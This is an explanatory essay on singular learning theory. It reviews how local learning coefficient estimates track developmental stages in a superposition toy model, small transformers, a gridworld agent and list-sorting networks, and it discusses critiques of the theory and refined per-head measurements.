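Chen and colleagues tested the argument on a network small enough to analyse almost completely. Elhage and colleagues had introduced this toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the main version, the network receives six numbers, compresses them to two and tries to reconstruct the original six. Only one of the six is nonzero in any example. Its position is random, and its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The output is

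f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases, which makes 18 parameters in all.

Each input has its own column of two numbers in W, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. When one input is active, its effect on another's output depends on the angle between their arrows. If the arrows are at right angles, it has no effect. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, it gives a negative value, which the ReLU turns into zero. A network with zero biases and four arrows of length 1, spaced 90 degrees apart, therefore reconstructs four of the inputs perfectly. If it ignores the other two, its loss is 1/9, because one of those two is active a third of the time and the average squared error is then 1/3.

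The tips of these four arrows form a square. Chen and colleagues proved that this square and other regular polygons, which they call k-gons, are critical points of the loss. With six inputs, they catalogued 18 families of critical points. A 5-gon represents five inputs and a 6-gon represents all six. Adjacent arrows in these two polygons are less than 90 degrees apart, so they interfere a little, and negative biases partly correct this interference.

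The names also record unusual biases. A plus sign marks an ignored input whose bias is 1/12, so that the network always outputs that input's average value. A minus sign marks a corner of a 4-gon whose bias is so negative that its output never activates. Four of the solutions are enough to follow the main results:

| Solution | Inputs represented | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺-gon | 4 | about 5 (estimated) | 0.10417 |
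| 5-gon | 5 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 5 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 6 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The exact LLC of each figure is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. Around a 6-gon, only a rotation of the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count and the LLC is 17/2. In a 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which frees three more directions and reduces the LLC to 14/2.

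### The transition in the posterior

Chen and colleagues tested whether the posterior jumps by sampling it at a range of dataset sizes, with ten datasets of each size. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that should visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They then classified every sampled setting by its polygon and number of positive biases.

The formula predicts that the 6-gon overtakes the 5-gon when

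0.02055n = 1.5 ln n + 2.75,

at n = 601. In the samples, the dominant solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700. With five inputs instead of six, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the 4⁺-gon never dominated even though its loss is lower than the 4-gon's. The formula predicted this too. With four inputs, the 4-gon already has zero loss, and it dominated at every sample size.

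The results are good evidence that Bayesian transitions occur at moderate sample sizes. The close match at 601 is weaker evidence for the formula, because it depends on the constant 2.75. Without this constant, the predicted crossover would be at about 445. Chen and colleagues obtained 2.75 by assuming that the prior, which favours small weights, accounts for most of the difference between the constant terms. They say that these terms are not well understood.

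The published set-up is also inconsistent about the scale of the loss. It defines the posterior with half the squared error but calculates the crossover with the full squared error. If the sampler used half the squared error, the formula should have given about 1,300, which would not match the observed crossover. The observed position suggests that the sampler used the full error, but the text does not confirm this.

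The sampler had limits with both small and large datasets. Below about 400 examples, the posterior was so spread out that many samples were hard to classify. At 4,000 examples, most of its random walks stayed near the polygon where they had started, and only one that started near a 5⁺-gon reached the 6-gon.

### The transitions in training

Chen and colleagues trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples with six inputs. They started one set of runs close to a 4-gon so that the network would pass through high-loss critical points early, and another 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The loss repeatedly settled at the loss values of the known polygons. When it dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they describe as opposing staircases. In their main example, the network went from a 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to a 4⁺-gon and then to a 5-gon.

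The estimates were least reliable at the most degenerate polygons, where some were negative, but Chen and colleagues still considered the ranking of the polygons correct. Fewer than a third of the 30 random seeds in the first set produced a transition.

Neither set of runs started from an ordinary random initialization. One started from a 4-gon, which is a simple solution, and the other from the posterior at n = 100, which also favours simple solutions. The experiments therefore show what happens after a network reaches a simple region, but not why training would go there first. The rising complexity is also not specific to singular learning theory. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on deep linear networks that found the same general tendency using other measures of complexity.

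No transition clearly appeared in both the posterior samples and the training runs with six inputs. The jump from the 5-gon to the 6-gon was the clearest in the posterior, but SGD never made it. SGD did move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon. The formula predicts a Bayesian transition between these two at about n = 380, but that is just inside the range where the posterior samples were hard to classify.

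### Bayesian antecedents

Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that a transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions. A Bayesian transition, however, may have no counterpart in training, for example because the two regions are far apart or separated by a high loss barrier. Chen and colleagues suggest that SGD may be able to move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon but is very unlikely to do so at any one step.

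They compared the free energies for the eight transitions they had seen in training. Six appeared to have Bayesian antecedents. The other two were inconclusive, because the predicted crossovers fell at such small sample sizes that slight changes in the LLC or the constants could remove them.

An antecedent requires only that the two regions swap places in a ranking by free energy, even if a third region holds nearly all the probability. For example, SGD sometimes moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. With the published values, the formula gives a corresponding Bayesian crossover at about n = 1,600, when the odds in favour of the 6-gon over either of them exceed 100 million to one. The 5-gon and 5⁺-gon swap ranks there, but the posterior as a whole hardly changes.

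The hypothesis also does not predict when a transition will occur during training. The crossover at n = 380 does not correspond to any particular step in a run that used 1,000 examples throughout. The hypothesis does rule out some transitions. If a transition lowered the loss, the LLC and the constant, the new region would have had the lower free energy at every sample size, so there would be no crossover to act as an antecedent. Stages in which the LLC falls, which Hoogland and colleagues (2024) report in transformers, are therefore harder to explain with the hypothesis.

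### Is gradient descent close enough to Bayesian inference?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed the 2023 research programme of Hoogland and colleagues and considers it one of the most interesting in its field. But she argues that ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so a theory of it does not automatically apply to an algorithm that people can run. She suggests extending the theory to SGD or another practical algorithm, such as a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that approaches the posterior over time. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the algorithm takes, much as the LLC determines how much data a Bayesian learner needs.

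In the toy model with 4,000 examples, even a sampler designed to follow the posterior mostly failed to reach the region that the posterior favoured. Gradient descent is not designed to follow the posterior, and its steps depend mainly on the local slope. A region's low free energy therefore does not guarantee that training can reach it in a realistic number of steps.

The 2023 programme points to a common cause, the geometry of the landscape, which makes the fourth premise plausible. But Kosoy's objection still stands, because a shared landscape doesn't determine which routes an algorithm can take through it. She also asked what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, since the free energy formula applies to many models that nobody would expect to learn well.

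Joar Skalse discusses that second problem in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), but rejects the objection about gradient descent because he thinks experiments show that it behaves quite like Bayesian sampling. A commenter replied that the difference matters more than many people realize, and cited networks trained on modular addition that sometimes memorize their examples even though a general solution exists. Skalse answered that memorization has some posterior probability, so it should happen occasionally, and asked whether it happens more often than the theory predicts. The exchange included no figures that would settle this.

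Skalse's main target is the claim that the theory explains generalization, the ability of a trained network to do well on new data. He argues that a low LLC need not mean a simple function, and offers a model that represents polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest LLC, because more of the parameters can vary without changing the function, even though the constant function f(x) = 1 seems the simplest fit.

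The example does not quite work as stated. If the loss covers a range of x values, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to the LLC, however many weights are multiplied together in it, so the most degenerate settings for both functions have an LLC of 5/2. The only advantage of x⁴ is a higher multiplicity, which matters much less than a lower LLC would. The general point still holds, as the lookup-table model of Lau and colleagues shows.

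Murfet replied that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all. He agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data, and accepted that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression. These concessions matter less for the argument about stages, which needs regions with different losses and LLCs, whether or not the low-LLC functions look simple to a person. Skalse himself thinks the theory could help explain sudden changes in training.

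Two of Skalse's other objections do affect the stages argument, because they concern the conditions of the free energy formula. The formula relies on unlimited data, and it requires the loss to be analytic, which it may not be for networks with ReLU neurons. Skalse considers the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes. A random walk would spend most of its time away from the point where the axes cross, even though that point is the most singular. A smooth approximation of this loss would be flatter around the crossing, and the walk could get stuck there.

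A defender of the theory replied that whether the formula is useful at realistic sample sizes is an empirical question, and cited its success on the toy model. That model also has ReLU outputs, and its loss is not analytic at the 4-gons, so the test covers part of Skalse's second objection. But the two solutions behind the main prediction, the 5-gon and the 6-gon, are among the better-behaved ones. The toy model also has only 18 parameters, so it gives little indication of how large the formula's errors would be in a network with billions.

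### Attempts to close the gap

The most direct recent attempt, *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026), models the long-run behaviour of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. Particles reach some parts of such a material more easily than others, and in the model the degeneracies of the loss landscape strongly affect how SGD spreads late in training. Hennick and De Baerdemacker find that, with reasonable settings, the local steady state of plain SGD, if there is one, is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how accessible each part of the landscape is. Tempering changes how strongly the loss affects the posterior, as the inverse temperature does in LLC estimation.

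Adjusting for accessibility addresses the weakness Kosoy identified, and it fits the toy model, where the posterior favoured a 6-gon that SGD never reached from a 5-gon. However, the result applies to a local steady state late in training. Many developmental stages occur early, while the network is still moving from one region to another, and knowing where SGD eventually settles is not enough to determine the order of those moves.

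*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. There, a system learns from rewards and its own behaviour changes the data it receives, so the assumption of independent examples from one fixed distribution fails. The paper derives a free energy formula for a generalized form of Bayesian inference that includes rewards and allows for changing data. The trade-off between accuracy and complexity therefore applies to a wider range of problems, but the learner is still idealized, and applying the result to an actual training run has yet to be justified.

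## Stages measured in small transformers and other networks

Chen and colleagues could list the toy model's solutions in advance and match each plateau to a polygon. No one has such a list for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, divided each run into stages by the shape of the resulting curve, and then looked for changes in the network that matched those stages.

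### Two transformers

Their language model has two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. It has no MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that most transformers place between attention layers. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, using a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They chose this design so they could compare their results with those of Olsson and colleagues, who had studied induction heads in models of the same type.

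The second transformer has about 50,000 parameters, does include MLP layers, and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each training sequence has its own hidden list of numbers **t**, drawn at random. The sequence shows pairs (x, y), where

y = **t** · x + noise,

and the noise has a variance of 0.125. For each new x, the network has to predict y from the pairs already shown. Because every sequence has a fresh **t**, the network can't memorize the answers and has to work out **t** each time. The theoretically best prediction for this task is known, which makes the network's behaviour easier to interpret than that of a language model.

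### From a curve to stage boundaries

LLC estimates are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them with a Gaussian process. They then calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step, because both the loss and the LLC change more slowly as training goes on. They defined a stage boundary as a checkpoint where the slope is zero or reaches a low point close to zero without crossing it.

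A boundary can thus be a turning point, where the LLC switches between rising and falling, or a pause, where it slows down and then continues in the same direction. Turning points don't depend on whether we measure the slope against t or log t, because the slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so both are zero at the same steps. A pause can appear or disappear depending on that choice and on the tolerance for "close to zero". In the regression model, the boundary at 40,000 steps is a turning point, and the one at 126,000 steps is a pause between two periods of decline.

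Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the choice between t and log t, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure finds the boundaries without further human judgment.

The estimates also depend on the sampler. The usual temperature would have required very small sampling steps, so the researchers used a much higher one. For the language model, they set nβ to 21.7, while the usual rule gives about 72,000 for a million examples. With their setting, an LLC estimate of 21.7 means that random disturbances to the weights raise the loss by one nat on average. The curves therefore describe a fairly wide area around each checkpoint, although the LLC is defined for an infinitesimal neighbourhood.

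They also used a strong pull towards the checkpoint, with γ = 100 for the language model and 13.3 for the regression model. This affects how much each direction counts. If the loss rises as ½hw² in some direction, the exact LLC includes 1/2 for that direction whatever the value of h, but the estimator gives

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

With the language model's settings, a direction contributes half its full value to the estimated LLC when its curvature h is about 4.6, and less when the loss is flatter. The estimate can therefore rise when shallow directions become steeper, even if degeneracy doesn't change. This is a reason to read the LLC curves as reflecting both degeneracy and curvature.

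The strong pull kept the estimates stable even at checkpoints that were not at a minimum. In the regression model, estimates repeated with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 4.2, averaged over training. Hoogland and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this stability, but they speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of another landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point.

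### Stages in the language model

The procedure divided the language model's training into five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common three- and four-token sequences, and use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
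| LM5 | From 17,000 | None |

Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows another in LM1's training data. These bigram statistics give the best prediction a model can make from the current token alone. LM1's predictions came closest to them at about step 900, when the difference was 0.3 nats, then moved away as the model began to use more of the text.

One sign of this wider view in LM2 is that the model began to depend on its positional embedding, the trained vectors that encode each token's position in the passage. Removing the embedding made little difference at first, but from LM2 onwards the loss without it diverged from the normal loss. The model also got much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. The test for this compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences of each length with the loss at the same position in ordinary text.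 A general improvement in the use of context would affect both losses, so the comparison isolates what the model had learned about these sequences in particular.

Two heads in the first layer and two in the second formed the induction circuit. The first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. The second-layer heads began to match repeated text in LM4, as in-context learning improved. But the heads had started to read from and write to a shared part of the network's internal state in LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. Boundaries in the LLC curve are therefore a poor guide to when a circuit begins to form.

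Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LM5. They drew no conclusions from this stage because its LLC estimates are the noisiest and the procedure could have split it further.

The order of these stages resembles a pattern Olsson and colleagues found across fully trained models of different depths. Models with no attention layers learn bigrams, models with one learn three-token patterns that may contain a gap, and models with two learn induction. Here, a single two-layer model went through a similar progression during one training run.

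A separate one-layer model changed in the same ways as the two-layer model, also at step 900. Its predictions were closest to the bigram statistics, its positional embedding became useful, and it began to improve on the common sequences. But step 900 was the second boundary in its LLC curve, because the LLC had already started to fall at about step 400 and kept falling until step 900. The researchers did not investigate that fall closely. So two models can change behaviour in the same way at the same step even if their LLC curves had different shapes before it.

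### Stages in the regression model

The regression model also had five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predictions close to zero, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Worse performance on unusually large inputs; many weights shrink towards zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same trends continue, and the shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
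| LR5 | From 320,000 | None |

Zero is the best prediction for a network that doesn't use the examples, because the entries of **t** are equally likely to be positive or negative. Just after the end of LR1, the average squared prediction fell to 0.1, below the variance of the noise in y. LR1 is the counterpart of the bigram stage, since both models first learned the best prediction they could make from the current token and later learned to use the context.

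In LR2 the network learned to estimate **t** from the examples. Near the end of this stage, its token and position embeddings began to occupy fewer dimensions and line up with each other, and several attention heads settled into patterns that no longer depended on the input.

In the later stages, the network continued to improve on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large values of x. Its ability became more specialized to the range of inputs it saw in training. A test on typical inputs alone would not have shown this change.

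### Agreement across seeds and the Hessian comparison

Hoogland and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the training data. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them the procedure divided LM5 into further stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation.

This makes it unlikely that the stages are specific to one run, and it means their order doesn't depend on one lucky set of initial weights. That is compatible with the lottery ticket conjecture, since every random initialization of a large enough network might contain suitable subnetworks for each stage.

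As a second check, the researchers tested whether an older and simpler measure would have revealed the same boundaries. For the regression model, they tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and its trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. Curvature and the LLC rose together in the first part of LR2, but at about 20,000 steps curvature began to fall while the LLC was still rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, until curvature began to rise again at about 120,000 steps. By the researchers' count, the Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries.

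The comparison shows that the LLC curve carries different information, even though the estimator is sensitive to curvature. It is weaker evidence that the LLC is the better guide to development, because it uses the LLC's own boundaries as the standard. A fairer test would first list changes in behaviour and then check which measure marks them more accurately. The loss would also do quite well on this test for the regression model, where it clearly shows the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps. It shows the boundaries less clearly in the language model, so the LLC adds more there.

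### Stages in which the LLC falls

The estimated LLC fell in stages LM3, LR3 and LR4. The free energy argument leads us to expect it to rise, so these stages need another explanation.

The best candidate for the regression model is a collapse in its layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals to a standard size and then multiplies each one by a trainable weight. During LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of these weights in the final normalization went to zero, although training included no explicit penalty to push them there. The network then computed its prediction from a handful of signals, and many of the parameters that had contributed to the others stopped affecting the prediction.

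The effect on the LLC can be large because one normalization weight can switch off many others. Suppose a normalization weight g multiplies a signal to which k other weights v₁, …, v_k contribute. If the network uses the signal, the data determine the k products g·v₁, …, g·v_k, which together add k/2 to the LLC. If the network does not use the signal and g is zero, the other weights can take almost any values, and the loss nearby depends only on g², so the contribution is 1/2. For k = 10, the contribution drops from 5 to 1/2.

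Hoogland and colleagues give three reasons for treating this as a conjecture. First, the theoretical argument requires the weights to reach exactly zero in the limit of unlimited data, and real weights only come close. In the intermediate layers they shrank to small values but stayed much further from zero than in the first and final normalizations. Second, the fall may have other, unidentified causes. Third, a causal account would need a better theory of how gradient descent relates to Bayesian learning.

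The first of these problems may matter less for the estimated LLC than for the exact one. If g shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the curvature in each of the other k directions falls a hundredfold. With the regression model's sampler settings, the contribution of a direction with h = 2 would fall from about 0.45 to about 0.05, so the estimate would drop almost as if g had reached zero, while the exact LLC stayed the same. This makes the collapse a more plausible explanation for the measured curve, but the curve becomes weaker evidence that the landscape grew more degenerate in the strict sense.

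The fall in the LLC during LM3 is harder to explain. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may reflect an interaction between heads. But the one-layer model's LLC also fell for a while, before a similar bump in the loss, and a one-layer model cannot form the standard induction circuit. So the fall in LM3 may have little to do with the circuit that was forming at the time.

Hoogland and colleagues cite some precedent for declining complexity, including research on grokking and work by Angelica Chen and others on language models that learn syntax, in which two measures of complexity spiked when syntactic attention patterns emerged. But they call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem. The free energy formula favours a lower LLC when the loss is unchanged, which explains the direction of the change but not its timing. In LR3 and LR4 the loss on typical sequences and the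 LLC both fell, so, ignoring constants, a Bayesian learner would have favoured the later solutions from the start. The delay must come from something about the route that gradient descent takes, which singular learning theory does not yet describe.

### Structure that forms and later disappears

A network can also lose a general ability while its complexity rises. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the same kind of regression problem but drew each **t** from a limited set. A network can then learn either of two solutions. Ridge regression estimates **t** from the examples without restricting it to the set, so it also works for new tasks. The specialized solution uses only the tasks in the set, weighted by how well they fit the examples. It is more accurate than ridge regression on those tasks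 but less accurate on others.

When the number of tasks was intermediate, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression and later switched to the specialized solution. Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off between loss and complexity. In their account, the transformers learn ridge regression first because it is simpler, then switch because the specialized solution has lower loss. They supported the explanation with LLC estimates.

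This fits the free energy argument much better than the falling stages do. It also shows that a structure that appears in one stage can disappear in the next. The loss of performance on large inputs in LR3 and LR4 is a different case, because every sequence there had a new **t**, so the network had no limited set of tasks to specialize in.

### A gridworld agent

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trained an agent to walk through a grid to a piece of cheese by the shortest path. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes. In the rest, it was equally likely to be anywhere.

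Regret, the best achievable average reward minus the agent's own average reward, replaces the loss. The LLC measures how degenerate the regret is as a function of the network's weights. The theory predicts qualitatively that training should go from simple policies (rules for choosing the agent's moves) with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

The agent went through three phases. In the first, it moved up or left with equal probability. In the second, it moved towards the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the cheese if possible. In the third, it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, the regret quickly dropped and the estimated LLC quickly rose, forming the same opposing staircases as in the toy model.

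Each phase's policy is also intuitively more complex than the last. An agent that always moves up or left needs almost no information about the cheese's position, yet given enough moves it will reach the corner, where the cheese is a third of the time. The second policy depends somewhat on the cheese's position, and the third depends on it everywhere. If training stopped during the second phase, the agent would look competent whenever the cheese lay on its way to the corner.

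This experiment has an advantage over the transformer study because the theory predicted the direction of change in both quantities. The prediction is fairly weak, though, because it doesn't cover how many phases there will be, which policies they will involve or when the transitions will happen. The falling stages in the transformers also show that the pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

### How much the matching proves

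Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first and then looked for changes that matched them. With enough measurements to choose from, some will match by chance. If a measurement changes at a random step between 100 and 20,000, drawn uniformly on a log scale, the change has about a 28% chance of falling within 20% of one of the language model's four boundaries. We would therefore expect about three out of ten unrelated measurements to match.

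Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Induction heads and in-context learning were the obvious things to look for in this architecture, since Olsson and colleagues had already linked them. The bigram score also has a clear minimum near a boundary. The researchers reported two stages in which they found nothing, which suggests that they didn't accept just any change as a match. But the runs with different seeds support the boundaries more than the interpretation, because a boundary can recur in every run without being connected to the event assigned to it.

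Even a perfect match would not establish causation. Forming induction heads might change the degeneracy of the loss landscape, the degeneracy might determine when the heads form, or something else might cause both. Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence and leave the causal connection to future work. One could test it by preventing the induction circuit from forming and checking whether the boundaries around LM4 disappear.

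Barez and colleagues point to recent calls for claims about the internals of networks to be falsifiable and reproducible. Repeating the runs with different seeds addresses reproducibility within these two settings. Falsifiability is more difficult because the method finds a boundary only when it has estimates from both sides of it, so it describes a completed run. The free energy formula gives a sample size for a Bayesian transition but no training step. Forecasting the next transition from the curve so far, before seeing the rest of the run, would be a harder test, and a correct forecast would be much stronger evidence for the theory.

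It is also uncertain whether plateaus would appear in much larger models. The largest models in which Aoyama and colleagues timed induction heads are more than 2,000 times larger than the language model here. Computation is probably not the main obstacle to testing this. The computation needed for an LLC estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to deep linear networks with 100 million parameters. Estimating the LLC at all the checkpoints of the two-layer model took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and later runs with fewer samples took about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips.

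The more serious problem is that a large model may learn many things at overlapping times. Suppose each new circuit takes 5% of a run to form and starts at a random moment. With five circuits, there is about a 77% chance that none is forming at a given time, so the LLC curve will have many flat stretches. With a hundred circuits, the chance is 0.6%, and the curve will look smooth even though every circuit forms in its own distinct stage. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages in the LLC of a whole network. To detect finer changes, they propose estimating the LLC of individual components, or on particular kinds of data.

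## Which parts of a network change at each stage

An LLC curve for a whole network can show when something changed during training, but not which weights changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures the LLC of one attention head at a time, in the same two-layer language model that goes through stages LM1 to LM5.

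### The refined local learning coefficient

A refined LLC is an LLC calculated for part of a network, for different data, or both. The weight-refined version freezes every weight outside a chosen component and measures how freely the component's weights can change without raising the loss much. The data-refined version uses the loss on data that differs from the training mixture, such as computer code.

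Let v be the component's weights, u* the frozen values of all the others, and L′ the loss on the chosen data. The refined LLC is the volume-scaling exponent λ for the settings v near v* that satisfy

L′(u*, v) − L′(u*, v*) < ε.

The sampler works as before, except that it moves only the component's weights and draws its batches from the chosen data.

The refined LLCs of the parts do not add up to the LLC of the whole. In the two-weight example with loss (1 − ab)², the LLC at a = b = 1 is 1/2. Freezing b at 1 leaves the loss (1 − a)², which also has an LLC of 1/2. Freezing a gives the same value, so the two parts add up to 1. A frozen weight can't compensate for changes in the other, so each weight looks more constrained than it is in the full network.

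Changing the data also creates a problem, because weights that minimize the loss on a mixture of text need not minimize it on code alone, and away from a minimum the estimate reflects slope as well as degeneracy. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate, but they believe the estimates rank the heads correctly. That is plausible but not certain, since SGLD misranked some of the small networks that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues tested.

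### Types of attention head

The model has eight heads in each layer; 0:7 means head 7 in the first layer, and 1:6 means head 6 in the second. The heads' refined LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched a separate classification based on what each head does.

That classification has four types. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend to the previous token, 0:5 attends to the current token, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. The other eleven are multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four here, which may have other tokens in between. The multigram type is partly a leftover category, but removing one of these heads tends to make the network worse at predicting multigrams.

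In the second layer, heads with a higher refined LLC had memorized more multigrams, while heads with a lower one followed rules that are easy to describe, such as induction or matching brackets. The refined LLC therefore agrees quite well with our intuition about how long a description each head needs.

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss on code from GitHub. Because code repeats variable names and syntax, they expected higher refined LLCs for the induction heads. They expected lower values for heads that had learned phrases rarely found in code. Both predictions were correct. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on the training mixture, but on code the value for head 1:6 was clearly higher.

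This suggested that 1:6 had specialized in the kinds of repetition found in code. To check, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average and looked for the tokens whose loss rose most. The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7. This method differs from the LLC, but it relies on comparing selected examples.

### The multigram circuit

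Until about LM3, the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in different layers then began to predict more complex multigrams together, displacing some of the simpler ones. They tested this by computing a refined LLC with a one-layer transformer's output as the data. This LLC indicates how much of a head's information is about patterns that a one-layer model could also predict.

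Early in training, these values were close to those for ordinary text, but the two diverged from around LM3. The relative decline was large in the previous-token, current-token and induction heads because they took on other roles. It was also large in the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because removing those heads had mainly affected multigrams throughout training.

At step 8,500, removing head 0:7 harmed the prediction of one set of multigrams. By the end of training, removing it mainly harmed the prediction of closing brackets, which head 1:5 in the second layer also specialised in. Perhaps 0:7 and its neighbours had started to pass information to 1:5.

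Wang and colleagues tested this with path patching, which changes the signal between two components without changing their other connections. They replaced the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to 1:5 with an average. With this replacement, the loss on nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, increased at about the point in training when the refined LLCs suggested a change of role. On unnested brackets, the replacement raised the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of LM5. K-composition, which estimates how strongly a later head uses an earlier head's output, began to rise between the multigram heads of the two layers during LM4.

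These checks don't depend on the LLC estimator, so they are good evidence that the cooperation exists, although the most direct test covers only one second-layer head and artificial sentences. The multigram heads were reorganizing while the induction circuit formed in LM3 and LM4, so a change in the whole network's LLC during those stages cannot be attributed to induction alone.

### Transformers that sort lists

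Researchers can read the changes directly from the weights of a smaller network. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The network receives the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted numbers so far, and predicts the next one. For example, if the list is 8, 3, 5 and the sorted part has reached 3, the answer is 5.

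A head can do this by attending to the smallest number above the current one and copying it to the output. Multiplying the head's weight matrices together gives tables that show which numbers it attends to and which it copies. The whole network's LLC changed along with these tables:

| Stage | What the heads do | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning | Both begin to copy numbers | Falls steeply | Rises quickly |
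| Head-overlapping | Both copy overlapping ranges of numbers | Fairly constant | Fairly constant |
| Vocabulary-splitting | Each copies its own ranges | Falls | Falls, then levels off |

Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that dividing the numbers between the heads is a simpler solution than having both handle the same ones. The division still appeared when they removed weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, although it was weaker and noisier. It is a more concrete explanation for a falling LLC than the one available for the regression model. But the LLC also fell slightly in a version with only one head, where no such division is possible, so the division cannot be the only cause.

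The heads' final roles depended on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. With an average gap of about 4.7, the split was stable. With an average gap of 2.2, one head's ranges kept shrinking and the LLC kept falling. That head then began to suppress the numbers that the other head copied, a behaviour called copy-suppression. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly, so the head made correct predictions a little more confident.

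When the average gap was similar, lists with the least varied gaps led to one head being almost switched off, lists with more varied gaps led to copy-suppression, and lists with the most varied gaps led to vocabulary-splitting. Further training on lists with small gaps could turn a splitting model into a copy-suppressing one, but returning to the original lists did not reverse the change. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the copy-suppressing solution's lower LLC makes it harder to leave.

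They identified the stages by eye from the curves and the tables of weights. They note that turning points in the curves alone would not have revealed the head-overlapping stage. In a three-head version, the third head switched to copy-suppression at around step 5,900. The loss on lists with small gaps fell at that point, but the switch was not visible in the LLC or in the loss on ordinary lists. A head can therefore change roles while the LLC curve stays smooth.

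### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how some quantity in a network responds to a small change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the method for neural networks. Suppose a small fraction h of the data comes from a new source. For a component C, let φ(w) be the rise in the original loss when only C's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is

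χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0,

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the Bayesian posterior near the trained weights. This equals

χ = −Cov(φ, L_new − L),

where L_new is the loss on the new source and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The second formula makes the method practical. Samples drawn for the original data are enough to estimate the response to many different changes, with no retraining.

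Suppose a component has one weight w and the ordinary loss is w², but the loss on one particular token is 3w². Giving that token an extra share h of the data changes the total loss to (1 + 2h)w². The loss now rises more steeply away from zero, so the samples stay closer to zero and ⟨φ⟩ falls from 1/(2nβ) to 1/(2nβ(1 + 2h)). The susceptibility is therefore −1/(nβ)².

A negative value means that changes to the component that hurt the network overall also tend to hurt its prediction of this token. Baker and colleagues call this "expression", because the component appears to support the prediction. A positive value means that such changes tend to help the prediction, which they call "suppression". They suggest thinking of susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC, but in this example the exact LLC is 1/2 for every small h, and only the curvature changes with h.

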